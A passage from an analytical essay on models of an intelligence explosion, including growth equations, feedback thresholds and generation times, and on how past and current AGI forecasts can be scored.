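- For r below 1, A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)). A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. With r = 0 the curve is a straight line.
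- For r equal to 1, A = e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- For r above 1, the formula is the same as for r below 1, but now the expression in the outer brackets shrinks. It reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A goes to infinity.

The table shows A for five values of r when k is 0.1, so A starts growing at 10% a year in every column.

| Years | r = 0 | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 1½ | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
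| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | past infinity |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | past infinity |
| 30 | 4 | 6.3 | 20 | past infinity | past infinity |

After five years the columns are still close together, so a short run of data says little about r.

In terms of r, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long, which gives the series in the retold version of Solomonoff's argument. *AI 2027* assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

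A can stand for different things. For r = 1, the textbook example is a population of animals, since twice as many animals have twice as many young. For r below 1, A can be a society's technology, as in the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model. If the number of researchers stays constant in that model, technology grows more slowly than exponentially because new ideas get harder to find. For r above 1, A can be the human population over the last million years. The economist Michael Kremer found that its percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which makes r about 2.

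Kremer's example also shows the risk of extrapolating a hyperbola. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a famous 1960 model extended a similar curve and predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The hyperbola fit past growth well, but the date it gave for an infinite population was useless as a forecast.

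In Good's version of the explosion, A is intelligence, so r depends on the scale used to measure it. If a measure grows exponentially, r is 1 for that measure but 0 for its logarithm. The equation is also only one of many possible choices. Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA log A, in which A eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord quotes Kurzweil's reason, that it is hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite information processing, from a finite world".

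### Efficiency in place of intelligence

Many modelers avoid the problem of scale by letting A stand for efficiency. Ord describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI already does research as well as a person, and A measures how much of this research a given amount of computing power can do. The feedback then works like this:

- The research workforce is computing power multiplied by A. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
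- Doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2^λ. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Each doubling of A also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.
- If computing power stays constant, the result is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore runs away if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, doubling A raises the workforce's output by 52%, but the greater difficulty offsets part of that gain, and the percentage growth rate is 15% higher as a result. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate is 13% lower.

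Solomonoff thought λ could be well above 1 for machines. Scientists communicate mostly by talking, so they have poor access to ideas their colleagues can't put into words. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so he expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. This was a guess about machines nobody had built, but it shows that a λ estimated from human laboratories may not apply to machines.

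Efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence, because one can count how much computing a fixed job takes. But with efficiency in place of intelligence, the model no longer describes an intelligence explosion. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". At the infinity point there would be an unlimited number of human-level researchers, but none of them would need to be cleverer than the first.

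Ord suggests treating such a model as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so if that brought greater gains. This seems right for the pace of research, but it doesn't establish how far the machines would surpass people, and more efficiency may not be enough for them to do so in every field. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

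### A model with assumed thresholds

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) keeps capability in the model and defines it as the average fall, on a logarithmic scale, in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks. This is a proper metric, at least for those tasks. But to run the model, Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1, then places AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80. These positions are illustrative and not supported by any measurement.

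The central quantity is a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share transmitted ÷ hardening

The recursive gain is how strongly a better AI system raises the productivity of later research. The share transmitted is how much of that gain survives testing, training and release to reach the next system. The hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. If the result is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while below 1 the effect shrinks toward zero over successive cycles.

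Burtsev varies only the recursive gain and gets these times:

| Recursive gain | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years in the top row are an input, because Burtsev chose the basic pace of research so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly when surveys of experts expect it. The 72 years follow from the chosen thresholds. Without feedback, the model takes 24x/(1 − x) years to reach capability x, so placing superintelligence at 0.70 would shorten the gap to 32 years, and placing it at 0.90 would lengthen it to 192. Moving this unmeasured threshold by a tenth of the scale has a larger effect than the weakest feedback in the table.

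Burtsev says that the scenarios are not forecasts and that several of the main parameters have no direct estimates. The model is more useful for separating fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Extra money and staff can make progress very fast while the reproduction number stays below 1. With a gain of 3, the number does rise above 1, but it peaks at only about 1.06, well before AGI, and at the time this would be hard to tell from an ordinary acceleration. A steep benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence that progress is self-amplifying.

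### Diminishing returns

Walsh gives an example in which gains halve with each generation, so the total improvement never exceeds a doubling. He supports it with the history of AI, in which systems often made easy gains at first and then became very hard to improve. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake". Allen argued that understanding a natural system more deeply takes more and more specialized knowledge. If so, even exponentially better AI might make slow progress, because the problems get harder at least as fast.

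Walsh's example has a ceiling only because the gains shrink so quickly. If they shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any level, but it takes 12,367 generations to reach 10. Returns can therefore diminish forever without imposing a limit, although this would hardly be an explosion unless the generations also became very short.

A harder objection to answer is Walsh's distinction between doing a task and getting better at improving. Chalmers had written that soon after people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh questions why this should be likely, since people find it much easier to learn a new task than to learn how to learn, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the last century.

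The comparison with people is not entirely fair, since people cannot repeatedly rewrite their own neurons. AI research is also a collection of tasks that machines can practice. Ord lists some that AI systems have already done, including finding better training algorithms, writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Walsh's distinction then becomes a question of how much getting better at these tasks speeds up the next improvement.

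### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are near the surface and bite at anything, while the later ones are deeper and warier. He gives three examples:

- Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after inflation.
- Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
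- The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more labor and money into them.

One reply is that AI systems doing research would be free of some human limits. Thorstad grants that people struggle to master ever larger bodies of knowledge and that machines would be better at this. But he expects machines' research productivity to fall too, because new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. He adds that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles.

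Solomonoff's argument still holds with the chip figures, however, because the number of researchers also compounds. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed rose eighteenfold over those doublings, so each took about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling of the chips also doubled the amount of research that machines could do, the next doubling would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long. The intervals would then be 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, which add up to about 4.7 years instead of 4.

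The drug and crop figures don't settle the matter either, because those fields have no comparable feedback. For example, a better heart drug doesn't help researchers discover the next one. Thorstad's examples show that β in the growth equation is above zero, but the forecast fails only if β is at least as large as λ.

The chip calculation assumes, though, that only research labor is in short supply. Thorstad separately objects that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If machines speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. For better hardware, the slow parts include mining materials, building factories and supplying electricity. This seems a stronger objection than the scarcity of ideas, since extra researchers can make up for harder problems but not for the time it takes to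 build a factory.

This argument is weaker against improvements in software, which don't require new factories. Thorstad answers that people have worked on algorithms for a long time and that some may already be close to the best possible. He also disputes the evidence for sustained growth. Bostrom, for instance, describes the rate of improvement as the amount of design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. He expects recalcitrance to be low partly because the first computer copy of a human brain would be easy to simplify and speed up. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason why they should continue until the copy became a superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that returns from such improvements might soon diminish.

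### Yudkowsky's returns on investment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the dispute as one about returns. An AI system invests mental work in improving itself and gets back a greater ability to do mental work. He borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. (This k has nothing to do with the k in the growth equation.) Yudkowsky sets out three positions:

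- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so w units of work bring a gain of only log(w). With 1,000 units, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the next gain to 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially, and AI gradually raises its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
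- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and an AI system can reinvest quickly by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers.

Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers did not make neurons any faster. An AI system could use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster brain, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than those of humans have.

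The point about reinvestment is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend economic growth, but it doesn't establish that k is above 1, because a feedback loop that people lack could still be weak. The evolutionary evidence, which Yudkowsky calls "incredibly oversimplified", covers only one stretch of the scale, below the human level. Thorstad makes the same complaint about Chalmers, who relied on the example of Turing. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement.

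### Generation time

The uranium example also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round lasts, as well as on k. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi's team had time to watch the instruments and shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The reaction was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in both cases, but each round is much shorter without the delayed neutrons.

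Ord makes this duration, the generation time, central to the theory of intelligence explosions. In the growth equation, feedback is continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, in which researchers have an idea, test it, train a new system and put it to work. If every round takes at least some fixed time, such as a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the gains, and no singularity can occur.

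Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Neither can make up for a failure of the other, as his two examples show:

- If round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, there is no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit.
- If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because those times add up to about 101 years.

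The first process is far faster for most of that century. Starting from A = 1, it produces a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. By then the second process has added barely 2. So whether growth has a singularity in the strict sense can be a bad guide to how dramatic it would be for people living through it.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, while improving the main training run of a language model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but these contribute only a small part of its capability, and such gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Burtsev reaches a similar limit by a different argument. With a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year cycle, an extra gain cannot double more than once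 every half-year, however many researchers or chips a company adds.

Growth can be extremely fast even if generation time has a minimum. Suppose the doublings in the retold version of Solomonoff's argument take two years, one year, six months and then three months, and can't get any shorter. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but from then on it rises sixteenfold every year. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generations, become a fast exponential once they can't get shorter, and finally level off. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

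### Measurements at AI companies

Companies have begun to publish evidence on whether AI is speeding up their research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives as its first finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Its second is that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's index of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to greater computing power and investment.

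These findings fit together if Thorstad's bottleneck argument is right. Suppose writing code makes up 30% of the work of AI research. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, research would go only 1.43 times as fast, and the speedup would be smaller if people still had to steer most of the changes.

In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the interview to the *Financial Times* and also credited the approach with a faster launch schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without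 people.

The two statements may be compatible. The report came out in October, and the interview also covers models released after it. "Major factor" is vague enough that it could describe a modest speed-up, and four variants of one model in five weeks are better evidence of how a company schedules releases than of the pace of research. If the statements do conflict, the report deserves more weight, because it assessed the whole research process, while the interview offered a general impression. Neither the report nor the interview would detect feedback between companies. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can each have a reproduction number below 1 and still form a self-amplifying system, because each one's improvements help the others.

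METR's estimate for Anthropic in the same month was higher, but at the low end of its plausible range, AI would have made research only about 1.24 times as fast, which might be close to what DeepMind calls insignificant.

None of these figures is an estimate of r, because a company whose research goes twice as fast could be following the same growth curve at double speed. Estimating r requires measuring how the growth rate changes as AI improves while the numbers of people and chips stay the same. METR's time horizon has doubled faster in recent years, so a curve fitted to it alone would give an r above 1, but larger budgets and new training methods could have caused the speedup without any help from AI systems doing research.

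Suppose a company holds its staff and chips constant, and its algorithms become three times as efficient in the first year. If they become four times as efficient in the second year, r is about 1.2, and the growth equation reaches infinity about 5.4 years after the start. If they become only two and a half times as efficient, r is about 0.8, and efficiency rises about sixtyfold in five years. Published estimates of how fast algorithms are improving now range from threefold to sixfold a year, a wider gap than the one that separates a runaway from a slowdown in this example.

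## What became of earlier dates, and whether a forecast needs a metric

Some forecasts of machine intelligence are now old enough to check. Scoring them fairly depends on what each forecaster wrote, and some wrote nothing testable. People nonetheless often cite these forecasts as embarrassing failures.

### Simon, Good and Vinge

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast failed whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. No machine could clean a hotel room in 1985, and one such job is enough to refute "any work" without a metric for intelligence.

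In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. This makes the forecast less dramatic but still wrong, because Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. His economic forecast was much safer, since he wrote only that people would be "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work.

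Simon had been more specific in 1957, when he predicted in a lecture he wrote with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes another claim from the lecture, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no year for this claim, so it can't be checked against a date.

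I. J. Good changed his date several times. Muehlhauser lists two of Good's guesses, 1978 (made in 1962) and about 1994, give or take ten years (made in 1970), and both were wrong. Good's best-known forecast is harder to grade because it gave only a rough probability. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but "more probable than not" could mean a chance as low as 51%, and a forecaster who gives events that chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

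Forecasters often grade stated probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 51% scores 0.26, about the same as a 50% forecast, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Good's phrase "more probable than not" could mean either 51% or 95%, so it can't be given a single score.

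Vinge's 1993 essay contains two forecasts. Walsh quotes the first, that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by 2023. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still ahead. The 2023 deadline has passed, but nobody can tell whether the first forecast was right. If a superhuman system appears in 2028 and runs on chips from 2023, Vinge's defenders could reasonably say that the means existed by 2023.

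| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Failed, 30 years late |
| Simon, 1957: machines handle the full range of human problems | None | Cannot be scored |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines can do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
| Good, 1962: explosive development in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen, but he gave no exact probability |
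| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Cannot be scored |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open, with no agreed test |

Some famous failed forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said many other quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context.

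The optimists were a minority. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

### The 2012 study of past predictions

A handful of famous forecasts is a poor sample, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a much larger one. It consisted of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

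The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took its midpoint.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules can create differences that the forecasters did not intend. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", which the midpoint rule could put 50 years apart although the forecasters probably meant much the same thing. The last rule also ignores differences in threshold, because it counts a date for superintelligence and a date for something slightly below human level as forecasts of the same event.

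The dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but many fell about twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). Such a date is suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that a mistake won't cause much trouble during a career. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that forecasters prefer such dates. They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

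They also compared these predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar pattern. This seems less damning than it sounds, because only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by 2012, so the failed group could not include anyone who had looked a hundred years ahead.

The study's most quoted conclusion, that experts' forecasts did not differ distinctively from anyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how people reached their predictions, with "expert authority" as one of the options. That option applied to 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had sometimes given reasons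 and sometimes just stated an opinion. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and MIRI added a warning to the paper in 2017.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
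| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, and adding some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. In the new version, the median date from AGI researchers since 2000 is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, although each group is small. The gap suggests that an average of public predictions depends heavily on who chose to speak, but it doesn't show which group is right. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

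The sample is also narrower than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned-up predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. So the study is weak evidence about what "experts" in general believed. Even after the corrections, the predicted dates differ widely, and it remains true that forecasters almost never found out whether they were right.

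### A forecast with written conditions

Forecasting websites try to solve this by fixing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, before anyone makes a prediction. On the website Metaculus, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened a question that about 1,900 people have since answered. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026. To count, a single software system has to:

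- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to unmask the machine
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary written instructions
- answer 90% of the questions correctly, on average, in a well-known collection of tests across many academic subjects
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a set of programming exercises, with only its first answer counting

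The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress while building the car. Four specialized programs joined together would therefore not count as AGI.

Any of three things can settle the question: a demonstration that a system meets all four conditions, a credible statement from its developers that it could meet them, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts of his choice. The criteria therefore still require some judgment, but they define what people have to judge.

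Nothing here depends on a unit of intelligence, yet the question gives a date that people can compare over time. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus, for this question and an easier version, has fallen from about 50 years to five. Copies of the page show what happened next:

| When | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
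| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The median date slipped by more than three years and then returned to the original month. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such a system would appear by October 2026. The question was still open that November. This counts slightly against their forecast, but events with a one-in-four chance usually don't happen.

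The wording of the Metaculus question has also changed. Manifold, a website where people bet play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which requires at least 75% on every subject in the academic tests and a 90% average. The newer Metaculus wording drops the 75% minimum. A system that averages 92% but scores 60% in one subject would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one, so dates forecast before and after the change are not strictly for the same event.

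A bigger dispute is whether the conditions capture what people mean by AGI. They could be too strict about irrelevant things. A system that did all office work better than people but couldn't handle tiny car parts would not count, and a judge might identify a very capable chatbot by asking for something its developers had trained it to refuse. The conditions could also be too lenient, because a system might pass all four tests without being able to learn anything new. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small number of bets put the chance that the conditions are too lenient at 76%. The person who opened that market will settle it by intuition, based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

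The easier version shows how criteria can become outdated. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that machines had met three of its four conditions, with only an old Atari game left. But he credited the three results to three different systems, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4. One condition involved a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and that contest was last held in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

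These are real defects, but they are easy to find because somebody wrote the conditions down.

### Why a missing metric might discredit a forecast

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last is just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes that it comes with no definition, in a Korean blog post whose title, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks whether anyone will be able to grade it. The report is otherwise unusually strict. It graded its ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. It judges predictions with several parts by all of them, not only the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no parts to check.

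Whether a forecast that leaves "AGI" undefined is worthless or just carries extra uncertainty about its meaning depends on when someone fixes that meaning. For example, "AGI" might mean a system that can take over coding at an AI company, one that beats professionals at nearly all office work, or one that beats people at every task, including physical ones. If the chances of these arriving by the end of 2027 were 60%, 10% and 1% (invented numbers), a reader who finds the three meanings equally likely could average the chances and get a vague but usable forecast of 24%.

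If the forecaster chooses the meaning afterwards, however, they have a 60% chance of being able to claim success, because any system that meets a harder standard also meets the easiest one. A hostile critic who chooses the hardest standard has a 99% chance of being able to declare failure. Neither result would be good evidence of how well the forecaster understood AI. This is the strongest reason to reject forecasts that lack a test, and the problem has occurred in practice. Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power turned a missed date into an early success.

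The other complaint is that untestable forecasts never improve. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts in any field make much better judgments if they quickly learn whether they were right, and that AI forecasters rarely get this feedback. Good's 1962 forecast is an example. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. The lizard was a useful intermediate step, but he gave no way to tell whether a machine had reached its level. When the forecast failed in 1978, nobody could tell from the failure whether he had been wrong about the lizard stage, the baby stage or the cost of computers.

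By contrast, Todd could learn from his mistakes within months, as he describes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributed his errors partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly to misreading low scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

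But Todd did this without a metric for intelligence, using test scores, hours and company revenue. The objection that errors teach nothing therefore applies to forecasts with no test at all, including "the Singularity is near" and "machines will be vastly more intelligent", but not to every forecast that leaves intelligence undefined. Armstrong and Sotala allow for this by recommending that people check the smaller predictions forecasters make along the way. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied their methods to five well-known cases, including a book of Kurzweil's predictions.

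### What forecasters can do without one

Forecasters can predict what machines will do instead of how intelligent they will be, as Simon did with chess, and such forecasts can be checked without defining intelligence. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks expert forecasts of particular AI achievements, such as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Six of the achievements came later than the experts expected and six earlier, and the errors were mostly small, which is a respectable record.

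A forecast with a clear test can be checked, but it can still be wrong. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need decades to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites was still about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had warned about forecasts of this kind, because they thought people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea.

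An effect can also turn out to mean less than people expected. Muehlhauser quotes a history of AI according to which many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue then won with an enormous search and could do nothing else. Simon's chess forecast was thirty years off, but even if it had been right, machines would not have been close to doing "any work". Naming effects works for claims that a machine will do a certain thing by a certain date, but it can't by itself support the further claim that this will start an intelligence explosion.

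Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. These effects are better chosen than chess because they are much closer to self-improvement. The software condition is fairly clear, but the research condition needs a rule for counting, since half of the hours, half of the cost and half of the important ideas could be very different amounts.

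Another defense is that several imperfect measures can agree. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This is sensible if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose each of three methods typically misses by six years. Their average typically misses by about 3.5 years if their errors are independent, but by about 5.6 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is only slightly better than using one method.

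The correlation seems to be high. The Metaculus page lists the November 2026 update from the AI 2027 forecasters among the reasons to expect AGI sooner, so people on the website are reading the models that their forecasts supposedly confirm. During 2025, the Metaculus median also moved from 2030 to 2033, while one of the AI 2027 forecasters moved from 2031 to 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Both may have been reacting sensibly to the same evidence, but their agreement still counts for less than agreement between independent forecasts. It is better evidence that progress has sped up than it is for any particular date, and it doesn't support claims about things that none of the methods measures, such as how far machines will eventually surpass people.

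Measurement can also be useful before anyone agrees on a theory. Daniel Fahrenheit was making good mercury thermometers by the 1720s, more than a century before physicists could properly explain what temperature is. People using thermometers with different liquids would agree about which of two days was hotter, but differ slightly about how much hotter. They could still learn the reading at which a lake would freeze. Similarly, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index mostly give the same ranking of systems by capability, and forecasters can study which values go with which practical abilities.

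AI tests, like thermometers, work only over a limited range. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so anyone measuring much lower temperatures needs another instrument and has to check it against the mercury thermometer where their ranges overlap. AI tests have the same problem at the top of their range. Existing measures can reasonably support a forecast of the next few doublings, but they provide very little information about a system a million times as capable as today's.

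### The burden on sceptics

The claim that superhuman AI is not near is also a forecast, so it too needs an event and a way to recognize it. Walsh's forecast of superhuman machines 30 or 40 years after 2016 has no better test than Vinge's.

Sceptics can also reinterpret their claims afterwards. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a famous attack on AI for RAND in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right about the methods of the time, and finds this impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers using those methods. His criticism holds up very well if read that narrowly, but much of it is wrong if taken literally, because digital computers now do many of the things he said they could not. Even an AI that behaved exactly like a person would not refute some philosophical objections, such as the versions of John Searle's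 Chinese Room argument that Armstrong and Sotala mention. Searle's argument is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. It may be a good argument about minds, but it gives no reason to expect such an AI later rather than sooner.

Not everyone who doubts a forecast should have to supply a full metric. A critic who only points out that "AGI 2027" has no definition, or that a growth curve depends on its scale, has made no prediction and doesn't need to offer a date. The forecaster has to fix the problem. But many critics go on to conclude that nothing dramatic will happen soon, which is a prediction they have to support.

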